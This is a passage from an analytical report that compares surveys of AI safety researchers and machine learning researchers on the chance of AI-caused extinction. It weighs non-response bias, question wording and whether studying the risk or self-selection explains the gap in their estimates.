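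lilly proposed inviting a smaller random sample and paying each person $100. Grace replied that the team had tried $100 the year before, and that it had, if anything, lowered the response rate. She still lists much larger payments to some respondents as a way to measure the remaining bias. If high payments persuaded reluctant people to take part and their estimates matched everyone else's, non-response would be much less of a concern.

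Non-response in ESPAI could explain the gap with safety researchers only if worried machine learning researchers were less likely to reply than others. The table shows how much less likely they would have to be, using the main extinction question from 2023.

| Safety researchers' median to match | Share of ESPAI respondents who gave at least that | How many times less likely such people would have to be to reply |
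|---|---|---|
| 10% (2020) | 47% | 1.1 |
| 25% (2026) | Less than 25% | More than 3 |

A bias of more than threefold in that direction is very hard to believe, because the invitation was vague and there are signs that worried people were keener to respond. On the question about long-run impact, where only 10% of respondents gave a probability of 25% or more, the bias would have to be about ninefold.

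Bias among the safety leaders is easier to imagine, but it would also have to be large. About a quarter of those who shared their answers gave 14% or less. For the true median among attendees to be as low as 14%, people with such low estimates would have to have been about a third as likely as the others to share their answers. Even then, the odds implied by the leaders' median would be about three times those implied by ESPAI's 5%.

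The choice of whom to invite could have had a larger effect than non-response. If the summit represented only about 30% of the field, including the other 70% could move the median a long way in either direction. The 2020 survey had the longest list of organisations and the highest response rate of the three safety surveys, and it also produced the lowest median, 10%. Its question was different, so the longer list may not explain the lower median. The table shows that ESPAI's median on the main extinction question would also have been 10% if researchers with higher estimates had been slightly more willing to reply.

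## How large is the gap when both groups answer similar questions?

No published survey includes large, representative samples of both groups answering the same numerical question about AI catastrophe. Any estimate of the gap between their answers therefore has to rely on small samples, studies of related groups, or similar questions from different surveys.

The odds implied by the published 10% median from 2020 are 2.1 times those implied by ESPAI's published median of 5%. The same ratio is 6.3 for the safety leaders' median of 25%, and 4.8 and 8.1 for Bensinger's medians of 20% and 30%. If differences between the questions explained the whole gap, these ratios would all fall to about 1 once the questions matched.

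### Studies that asked several groups the same question

When Müller and Bostrom surveyed their four groups in 2012 and 2013, they also asked about superintelligence and the timing of HLMI. The table shows each group's answer on existential catastrophe alongside some of its other expectations.

| Group | Year by which HLMI is 50% likely (median) | Chance of superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | "Extremely good" outcome (mean) | Existential catastrophe (mean) |
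|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2048 | 60% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on AGI | 2040 | 90% | 28% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 2050 | 55% | 31% | 6% |
| Most cited authors | 2050 | 50% | 20% | 8% |

The mean probability of existential catastrophe, weighted by the number of respondents, was about 22% among the conference participants and 7% in the other two groups, an odds ratio of 3.7. The AGI participants also gave a higher probability to an extremely good outcome than the most cited authors did.

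Different expectations about superintelligence, which the questionnaire described as machine intelligence that greatly surpasses every human in most professions, might explain some of the difference. The AGI participants thought superintelligence was very likely to follow within 30 years of HLMI, while the most cited authors gave it an even chance. But the philosophy participants gave it only 60%, close to the answers from the two less worried groups, and their mean probability of catastrophe was still 18%.

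That 18% may be too high, because some of the strongest sceptics at the philosophy conference did not answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker there and a philosopher known for his criticism of AI, refused to take part and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 non-respondents from the philosophy conference and the list of most cited authors, but only three replied.

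The odds ratio of 3.7 is only indirect evidence about the gap, because none of the four groups consisted of AI safety researchers and the field has changed a lot since 2013.

Field's survey included about ten safety researchers and found them more worried than academics or people in industry, but its five-point ratings can't be converted into an odds ratio.

### Two kinds of expert in a forecasting tournament

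The closest thing to a direct comparison is a tournament that Forecasting Research Institute staff ran from June to October 2022. AI experts, specialists in existential risk, and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions) all estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Grace and colleagues list each group's median with a 95% confidence interval, which indicates how much the median might have differed if other people had been drawn from the same pool.

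| Group | People | Median | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| General existential-risk experts | 15 | 4.75% | 1.9% to 14% |
| AI experts | Part of a group of 59 | 3% | 0.49% to 10% |
| Nuclear and biorisk experts | Part of the same 59 | 2% | 1% to 4.03% |
| Superforecasters | 88 | 0.38% | 0.10% to 0.75% |

The odds at 4.75% are 1.6 times the odds at 3%. On this evidence, most of the gap between the two groups disappears when they answer the same question in the same year.

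The samples are too small for much confidence in that conclusion. If the two intervals are independent and roughly symmetrical in log-odds, the odds ratio could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 11. A ratio of 0.2 would mean the AI experts were the more worried group, while 11 would be a larger gap than the one between the safety leaders and ESPAI respondents.

The two groups of experts may also have been unusually alike. People applied to take part, and two analysts sorted the applicants by their publication records. The experts included well-published AI researchers from leading university and company labs, but many had ties to the community concerned about existential risk. About 42% of all the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% of the experts had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on causes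 related to existential risk.

These figures combine all the experts, so the share among the AI experts could be higher or lower. A random sample of conference authors would almost certainly contain far fewer such people. Only about a tenth of ESPAI's respondents had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If some of the tournament's AI experts were effectively safety researchers, the ratio of 1.6 is too low.

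The existential-risk experts were also an imperfect comparison group because they were generalists, many of them at think tanks, and some may have known more about pandemics or nuclear war than about AI. Their median of 4.75% was far below the safety leaders' 25% in 2026, even though both groups forecast to 2100. The odds ratio between those medians is 6.7, slightly more than the 6.3 between the leaders and ESPAI. Part of the gap must come from the questions, since the tournament asked about literal extinction from AI, while the leaders could also count permanent disempowerment and causes other than AI.

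The largest disagreement in the tournament was between experts and superforecasters. The AI experts' odds were about 8 times the superforecasters', and the existential-risk experts' odds were about 13 times the superforecasters'. Comparing only the two groups of experts therefore understates the disagreement among all participants. Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion, with incentives to share good arguments, did not materially change the views of either the experts or the superforecasters.

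A follow-up in April and May 2023 found a much larger gap. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%, an odds ratio of about 200. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so the ratio can't measure the gap between two professions. The sceptics were also mostly superforecasters, with only two domain experts among them.

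### The safety leaders and ESPAI's 100-year question

Among the large surveys, the two most similarly worded questions are the one for safety leaders in February 2026 and ESPAI's 100-year question from October 2023. Both cover extinction and permanent disempowerment, and both have a deadline.

| | Safety leaders, 2026 | ESPAI 100-year question, 2023 | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 25% | 5% | 6.3 |
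| Mean | 34.1% | 14.4% | 3.1 |
| Upper quartile | 50% | 20% to 25% | 3 to 4 |

A quarter of each group answered at or above its upper quartile. ESPAI's upper quartile appears as a range because its published figures give only the width of the middle half of the answers, 19.9 percentage points.

The gap between the medians is about twice as large as the gap on the other two measures. ESPAI's answers bunch at 5% and 10%, and 41% of respondents gave 10% or more on this question. If a little over half had done so, the median would have been 10% and the odds ratio with the leaders would have been 3.0. The ratio of 3.1 between the means is therefore a better guide to the overall gap, although it gives more weight to the most worried people in both groups.

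Chance is unlikely to explain a ratio that large. If the 59 leaders were a random sample of a larger population, the plausible range for the ratio, given sampling error, would be about 2.3 to 4.2. But they were not a random sample, and this range doesn't account for bias in who was invited or who shared their answers.

The match is still imperfect. The leaders' question also included causes other than AI and milder kinds of disempowerment, but it covered a shorter period (about 74 years instead of 100). The leaders also answered more than two years later.

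The share of the leaders' 25% that comes from other causes is unknown. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* provides a rough limit. In its survey of a panel of experts in May and June 2026, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of the risk of a global catastrophe this century to AI, assuming rapid AI progress. Applying that share to the leaders' median would reduce it to 17%, and the odds ratio with ESPAI to 3.8. This probably removes too much, because the panel defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population, which a nuclear war or pandemic could cause far more easily than it could cause extinction.

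Matching the time periods would widen the gap. If the leaders thought the danger was spread evenly over the years, a 25% chance in 74 years would imply a 32% chance in 100:

1 − (1 − 0.25)^(100/74) ≈ 0.32

That would raise the odds ratio from 6.3 to 9.0. But the leaders expected AGI so soon that an extra 26 years would probably add little.

The difference in dates is harder to correct for. ESPAI's median for extremely bad outcomes did not change between 2016 and 2023, which is some reason to expect that it has stayed near 5%. But systems released since then can do many things that researchers in 2023 expected to take much longer, so a median of 10% in 2026 would not be surprising. A rise to 10% would roughly halve the odds ratio with the leaders.

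### Comparisons with the earlier safety surveys

Bensinger's second question resembles ESPAI's question about loss of control, and neither question set a deadline. Bensinger ran his survey in May 2021, about a year before ESPAI's second round, so AI progress between the surveys affects this comparison less than the one with the safety leaders.

Bensinger's respondents gave a median of 30% and ESPAI's 2022 respondents gave 10%, an odds ratio of 3.9. The means were about 40% and 20.5%, an odds ratio of 2.6. The odds ratio between the medians is 8.1 with ESPAI's main question instead, so comparing questions about similar causes removes about half of that apparent gap.

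Some of the remaining gap is probably because Bensinger's question covers a broader outcome. If that doubled the odds people gave, the odds ratio between the medians would fall to 1.9. Leaving out MIRI's staff and the people who named no employer lowers Bensinger's median to 26%. The odds ratio with ESPAI's 10% median is then 3.2, before any correction for the broader outcome.

The gap appears even smaller in the 2020 survey. Its medians were 5% for the next 50 years and 10% with no deadline, so the median for 100 years should be between 5% and 10%.

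ESPAI's 100-year median was 5%, so the odds ratio at the same deadline should be between 1.0 and 2.1. The means give a similar odds ratio, between 0.8 and 1.8, because safety researchers' 100-year mean should be between 12% and 23%, and ESPAI's was 14.4%.

The 2020 survey's definition of existential catastrophe was also broader than ESPAI's outcome. With a narrower definition, the safety researchers' answers would probably have been lower, and the two groups might have given almost the same estimates. But ESPAI was run in 2023, and safety researchers may have become more worried by then, as AI systems improved and many people came to expect AGI sooner.

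The table brings the comparisons together. The ratio divides the odds from the more safety-focused group by the odds from the other group.

| Safety-focused group | Comparison group | Odds ratio, medians | Odds ratio, means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety leaders, 2026 | ESPAI 2023, 100-year question | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| Bensinger 2021, question 2 | ESPAI 2022, loss of control | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Safety researchers 2020, no deadline | ESPAI 2022, main question | 2.1 | 1.6 |
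| Safety researchers 2020, adjusted to 100 years | ESPAI 2023, 100-year question | 1.0 to 2.1 | 0.8 to 1.8 |
| Existential-risk experts, 2022 tournament | AI experts, 2022 tournament | 1.6 | Not reported |

Similar wording doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the choice of respondents can matter more. The Harvard audience in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* answered a near-copy of ESPAI's main question, and the odds ratio between its mean and ESPAI's was 5.3, larger than any ratio of means in the table.

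### How many people give at least 10%?

Counting the people whose estimates exceed a threshold avoids some of the problems with medians and means. The count doesn't depend on whether a very worried person writes 60% or 95%, or whether a barely worried person writes 0% or 1%.

In Bensinger's survey, 11 of 19 researchers (58%) at four organisations gave more than 10% to question 1. In ESPAI's 2023 round, between 41% and 51% of respondents gave 10% or more to each of the three extinction questions. The difference looks modest, but many people answer exactly 10%, and they count towards ESPAI's share but not Bensinger's.

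A list of overlapping answers in *Existential risk from AI survey results* corrects part of this. At least two of the 19 researchers answered exactly 10%, so at least 13 (68%) gave 10% or more. With so few people, that result is consistent with a true share anywhere from about 46% to 85%, a range that overlaps with ESPAI's shares on the main question and on loss of control.

The other two safety surveys fall on either side. In 2020, the median was 10%, so at least half of the respondents gave 10% or more, close to the 47% who did so on ESPAI's main question. About three-quarters of the leaders surveyed in 2026 gave 14% or more, so at least that share gave 10% or more, compared with 41% on ESPAI's 100-year question. Whichever safety survey is the fairest match, a large minority of machine learning researchers gave estimates similar to those of many safety researchers.

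### Expert panels in 2025 and 2026

A regular panel that included both groups could settle much of the uncertainty. The closest is the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks computer scientists, economists, people in industry, policy experts and superforecasters for new forecasts every month. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reports no systematic differences between the expert professions, but its questions were about AI progress and its effects rather than extinction.

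In the panel's ninth survey, in May and June 2026, respondents estimated the chance that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. They gave one estimate assuming slow AI progress and another assuming rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks.

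| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| AI catastrophe, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The odds of catastrophe by 2100 are 5.4 times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. The same experts gave estimates for both scenarios, yet the difference is nearly as large as the gap between the safety leaders' median and ESPAI's. Two groups could therefore agree on how dangerous each rate of progress would be and still give very different overall estimates if they expected different rates. For a fully matched comparison, both groups would need to assume the same rate.

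Safety leaders expect rapid progress. Their median date for AGI is 2033, only a few years later than the date in LEAP's rapid scenario. Comparing their 25% with the LEAP experts' 10% in that scenario gives an odds ratio of 3.0. But the leaders' question covered every cause, and the LEAP median for a catastrophe from any cause in that scenario was 15%, which lowers the odds ratio to 1.9.

Both surveys behind these two ratios took place in 2026 and had the same deadline, which makes them easier to compare, but their outcomes only partly overlap. A pandemic that killed a billion people would count only in the LEAP survey, and a bloodless and permanent loss of human control would count only in the survey of safety leaders. The Forecasting Research Institute also gives a single median for the LEAP experts, who came from several professions, without separate figures for machine learning researchers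 or safety researchers.

The panel's results also suggest that superforecasters and experts disagree mainly about extreme outcomes. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert. In the 2022 tournament, however, superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI about ten times lower than experts did.

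### A range for the matched gap

Safety researchers would probably give about two to four times the odds of extinction that machine learning researchers give, if both answered the same question at the same time. If the typical machine learning researcher answered 5%, the typical safety researcher would answer between about 10% and 17%.

The lower end of this range reflects the tournament and the 2020 survey, which both suggest a ratio of two or less. The tournament's AI experts were probably closer to the safety community than most machine learning researchers are, so its ratio of 1.6 is more likely to be too low than too high. The upper end allows for the safety leaders, whose ratio is 6.3 by medians but about 3 by means. Their median deserves less weight because they were a small group invited to a meeting about existential risk, not a broad sample of their field.

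The direction of the gap is fairly well supported, since safety researchers gave higher estimates in nearly every comparison, across different years and question wordings. The main exception is the 2020 survey, whose results are consistent with no gap when the deadlines match.

The size of the gap is much less certain. The estimate of two to four is a judgement based on comparisons that each have a serious flaw, and a ratio of 1.5 or 5 would not be surprising. Many of the comparisons reuse the same ESPAI answers. If non-response made ESPAI's estimates too high or too low, most of the ratios would be wrong in the same direction, so their rough agreement does little to rule out such an error.

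A survey of moderate size could measure the gap directly. Individual answers to these questions typically have a standard deviation of 22 to 24 percentage points, so with 100 people from each group, the difference between the two means would usually fall within about 6 points of its true value. If safety researchers' odds were twice as high and the mean among machine learning researchers was still 14%, the means would differ by about 11 points, which such a survey could detect. ESPAI reached several times as many people on each of its extinction questions in 2023, and the 2020 safety survey reached 75. The simplest approach would be to ask safety researchers ESPAI's exact questions in the same month as the next ESPAI round.

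## Does studying AI risk raise estimates, or do worried people study it?

Safety researchers would probably give two to four times the odds of extinction that machine learning researchers give, even on a matched question. There are four main explanations for that difference:

| Explanation | How it would produce a gap | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Safety researchers know the arguments for danger better, and the arguments are persuasive | Estimates rise as people study, even among those who start out unworried |
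| Selection into the field | People who already think AI dangerous take up safety work | Estimates are high before people enter the field and change little afterwards |
| Peer influence | Colleagues pull one another's estimates together | People who know the same arguments differ by workplace, and change their minds when their colleagues do |
| Discounting | Machine learning researchers have careers invested in AI, so they play down its dangers | Estimates are lowest among people with the most at stake, and higher among outsiders |

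Several of these explanations could be true at once. A student who is already uneasy about AI might join a safety organisation, learn new arguments there and come to share her colleagues' views. Learning and selection are especially hard to tell apart, because either could produce higher survey estimates among people who know more about the subject.

The reason for the gap affects how much weight to give each group. If safety researchers give higher estimates because they studied the arguments, machine learning researchers would presumably raise theirs after doing the same. The safety researchers' higher median would mostly reflect who chose the career if the gap instead comes from worried people being more likely to enter the field.

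Selection alone could produce the whole gap. On ESPAI's main extinction question in 2023, fewer than a quarter of respondents gave 25% or more. Suppose 22 out of 100 researchers hold such a view and are three and a half times as likely as the other 78 to move into safety work. About half of those who move would then already put the risk at 25% or more, which matches the safety leaders' median. A bias of that size would not be surprising in people's choice of career, although it is hard to believe in their decision to answer a vaguely worded email.

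### ESPAI answers by prior thought

ESPAI included a question about how much thought respondents had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts lists the five possible answers, which ranged from "very little" (the respondent couldn't remember thinking about it) to "a great deal" (the respondent had a particular interest in it). "A lot" meant the respondent had thought about it enough to have their own views.

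Grace and colleagues report that in 2023 the median extinction estimate was 9% among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, and 5% among those who had thought "a little" or "very little" about it. If 9% is used instead of 5% for machine learning researchers, the ratio of the 2026 safety leaders' odds to theirs falls from 6.3 to 3.4.

The clustering of answers at 5% and 10% makes this effect look larger than it is. The people who had thought more gave a median of 9%, so at most half of them answered 10% or more. Across ESPAI's three extinction questions, about 46.5% of all respondents did. Since the people who had thought more made up roughly two-fifths of the sample, at least 44% of everyone else must also have answered 10% or more. On this measure, the two groups differ by at most six percentage points.

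Up to about a quarter of those who had thought more about the subject may have been safety researchers. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think a lot about it because they are already concerned, so we can't conclude from the difference that thinking raised anyone's estimate.

It can't show that study has little effect, either. Someone could form their own views after a few evenings of reading, whereas safety researchers may spend years on the subject.

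### A contradiction in the appendix

The same appendix also compares the groups' answers to the question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and the contrast is much starker. One table gives the share of each group that put more than 10% on the extreme outcomes, and the next gives each group's median.

| | Had thought less (621 people) | Had thought more (1,113 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Gave "extremely good" more than 10% | 68% | 41% |
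| Gave "extremely bad" more than 10% | 34% | 71% |
| Median for "extremely good" | 10% | 15% |
| Median for "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% |

These figures can't all be right. If 71% of the people who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, their median must be above 10%, not 5%. The figures for extremely good outcomes also conflict, since a group can't have a median of 15% if only 41% of its members gave more than 10%.

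The overall results suggest that the 71% is the mistake. Of the 2,704 people who answered this question, 38%, or about 1,030, gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 10% chance. The table's percentages imply that about 1,000 of them came from the two groups shown. That would leave only about 30 among the other 970 respondents, most of whom had presumably given the subject a moderate amount of thought. Their share would be 3%, far below the share in either group shown.

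The most likely explanation is that the 41% and the 71% were swapped between rows. If so, 41% of those who had thought more gave extremely bad outcomes a substantial chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The share among the other 970 people would be about 37%, between the two. The medians would also fit if "more than 10%" means "at least 10%". Grace and colleagues use the two phrases interchangeably elsewhere.

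This correction is an inference, but anyone can test it using the team's anonymised data, which is online. If it is right, the odds ratio between the two groups falls from 4.8 to 1.3, and people who had thought more were slightly more hopeful about extremely good outcomes as well as slightly more worried about extremely bad ones. Until someone recalculates the table, the 71% is not good evidence for either learning or selection.

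### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field measured knowledge more directly, by asking the 111 surveyed experts how well they knew four concepts from AI safety and four from machine learning. The safety concepts included instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. They also included scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems as they become more capable than people.

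| Concept | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it |
|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% |
| Logistic regression (a basic statistical method) | 2% |

Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. At least 37% knew a little about it.

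People familiar with AI safety concepts tended to be more worried. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41% of the rest. People more familiar with instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.23) and accounted for about 5% of the variation in answers.

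Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may owe more to unfamiliarity with the research than to disagreement with it. The results fit that explanation, but they fit selection equally well, since people who find the subject implausible have little reason to learn its vocabulary. The handful of safety researchers in the sample also contributed to the pattern, because they knew the concepts and strongly rejected the idea of simply turning AI off. About 26 people were familiar with scalable oversight, and about 15% of them agreed with the statement about turning AI off. If eight of the 26 were safety researchers who all disagreed, the share agreeing among the other 18 would be about 22%.

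People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", yet 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control. Some sceptics had understood an argument and rejected it. One complained that the reading in Field's survey extrapolated naively from data points.

That reading was part of a small experiment, the only randomised test of learning among these studies. The survey software assigned each person one of four short texts: an argument about alignment by Stuart Russell, an essay by Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, a vivid account of near-term AI by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or a magazine article that did not mention AGI or existential risk. Respondents rated the same nine statements before and after reading. Concern rose slightly, but the data were too weak to show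 that the texts caused the change.

Random assignment removes selection bias, because worried people were no more likely than others to receive Russell's argument. But only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per text, and the reading took less than five minutes, so the experiment could have detected only a large, immediate change of mind. It is weak evidence against the idea that machine learning researchers would become alarmed as soon as they saw the arguments, and it can't show what months of study would do.

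### Before and after an evening at Harvard

A public event in March 2026 seemed to change more minds. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, gave a 13-minute talk based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, by Kestin and Soares, compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey before and after the event.

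Participants answered ESPAI's main question, with an added instruction to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention". During the event, the median estimate rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Estimates rose most among people who said they had known little about the subject.

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
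|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Learning would produce this pattern, because newcomers had the most to learn. But the study had no comparison group that heard a different talk, and people who have just heard a speaker argue that AI will kill everyone may feel some pressure to agree, even in an anonymous poll. Newcomers may also be easier to persuade of anything, including claims they would reject after a fuller debate. The organisers asked about prior familiarity only after the event, so an impressive talk could have made some people feel they had known less beforehand.

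Before the talk, the audience's mean estimate already implied odds more than five times ESPAI's, although differences in the question and the date may explain part of that gap. The whole event then multiplied the odds by about 1.3. Whatever brought these people to a lecture with such an alarming title probably explains far more of their high estimate than what they heard there.

Familiarity also had no significant correlation with people's estimates before the event. If studying the subject raised estimates, the best-informed people should have arrived with the highest ones. But this comparison is flawed because everyone in it had chosen to attend. Someone who knew little about AI risk would probably have come only if they were already worried, while a well-informed person might have come out of professional interest. Knowledge and worry could therefore be strongly related in the wider population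 even if they were unrelated among attendees.

### Eight weeks of debate

If people disagree mainly because one side doesn't know the other's arguments, a long and careful discussion should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to test this in 2023, as a follow-up to the institute's tournament. Over eight weeks, 11 concerned people and 11 sceptics tried to work out why they disagreed. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

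| Group | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The odds ratio between the groups fell from about 330 to about 210, but even that modest change overstates how much the discussion persuaded participants. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) reports that six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates. Three of the six said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

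Both groups could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance of those arguments does not explain the remaining disagreement well. This is the best evidence against a simple version of the learning explanation. Its main weakness is how the organisers chose the sceptics. People easily persuaded by the arguments for danger had probably changed their minds earlier, and so would not have qualified as sceptics. Most of the sceptics were also superforecasters, who may respond to arguments differently from machine learning researchers.

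Karger and colleagues' earlier tournament also produced little agreement, and such results are common in other fields. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of scholars who had worked with their opponents said their beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

The concerned participants and the sceptics both gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The groups also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for such systems to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

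The two groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a broader set of bad outcomes. The concerned group gave a median probability of 40%, and the sceptics 30%, to serious harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a collapse in population or very low well-being. The odds ratio was about 1.6.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover dangerous abilities in AI systems, such as the ability to copy themselves and avoid shutdown. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

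Different starting assumptions underlay these disagreements. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The concerned participants were also more willing to trust multi-step theoretical arguments. One reader commented under the summary that this might have nothing to do with temperament, because anyone who predicts a break with the past has to rely on theory.

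If temperament plays a part, though, learning and selection become even harder to separate. People who trust long chains of reasoning would be more likely to find the arguments convincing and then take up safety work. The arguments would have changed their minds, but might have little effect on a typical machine learning researcher.

### Colleagues and careers

The debate also produced some evidence about peer influence. For both groups, a change in their own peers' views on AI risk by 2030 would be one of the most informative events. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is more likely because people would take such a change as a sign of surprising new information, although some might simply defer to their friends. Either way, people who rely on the same colleagues can end up with similar estimates without examining the evidence independently.

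MIRI's staff gave unusually high estimates in Bensinger's 2021 survey, which fits this explanation. Bensinger invited people at MIRI and the other organisations because they worked on long-term AI topics, so unfamiliarity with the basic arguments is unlikely to explain the difference. But MIRI may also attract unusually pessimistic people, and only five of its staff were identifiable in the results.

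The evidence that a stake in AI leads people to discount the risk is weaker. If a financial stake lowered estimates, researchers in industry should give lower ones than academics, yet the median extinction estimate in ESPAI was 5% for both groups. Superforecasters, most of whom have no career in AI to protect, gave much lower estimates than AI experts in the 2022 tournament, so people can reach very low estimates without a professional reason to play down the danger.

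In the 2023 ESPAI, the share of respondents who gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance fell with experience, from 54% of those with at least five years in their current field to 51% of those with at least ten and 48% of those with at least twenty. People with longer careers have more invested in AI, which could lead them to give lower estimates, but they may also have seen more bold predictions about it fail.

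Selection can also lower machine learning researchers' estimates, since people who think advanced AI is too dangerous to build may avoid or leave the field. Safety researchers have reasons for bias too. A commenter under the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that if safety researchers are right, they are among the most important people in history, which is flattering to believe.

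### What would separate learning from selection?

Together, these studies suggest that selection is the larger cause. In ESPAI, people who had thought more about the subject gave only slightly different estimates from everyone else. The Harvard audience was very worried before the talk began, and the sceptical forecasters barely changed their estimates after a median of 80 hours' work. Learning probably has some effect, especially among newcomers, but none of the studies followed people from before they took up safety work until years into it.

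The 2020 survey of safety researchers came closest to answering this. Respondents described how their views had changed since their first year in the field, and most had become less worried about a sudden takeover by a single AI system. Study may therefore lower some estimates, but the answers relied on memory and did not cover how respondents' views of the total risk had changed.

Some people took part in ESPAI in both 2016 and 2022. If those who studied AI risk in between raised their estimates more than those who didn't, that would be better evidence that studying the risk raises estimates than a comparison of different people in a single year. But growing worry could still have led them to study it.

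A training programme in AI safety could provide a much cleaner test. If it had more suitable applicants than places, it could choose among them by lottery and ask all of them for an estimate before the draw and again a year or two later. If selection explains the high estimates, all the applicants should start with high estimates, and winners and losers should stay close together. If the winners' estimates rose more, the programme must have caused the difference, through either its teaching or its social environment. Having some winners study the same material alone would help separate the two.

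Applicants to such a programme are already interested in AI safety, so ordinary machine learning researchers would need a second trial. The organisers could pay a random half of these researchers to spend several weeks studying the best arguments from both sides, and the other half to study something unrelated. The first group should read both sides because a rise in their estimates after reading only warnings would show that the warnings were persuasive, not that better-informed people are more worried.

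Such a trial would need about 330 people in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting an average rise of five percentage points, because individual estimates vary so widely. Recording everyone's estimate beforehand could reduce that to about 120 in each half, if people's earlier and later answers were strongly correlated (about 0.8).
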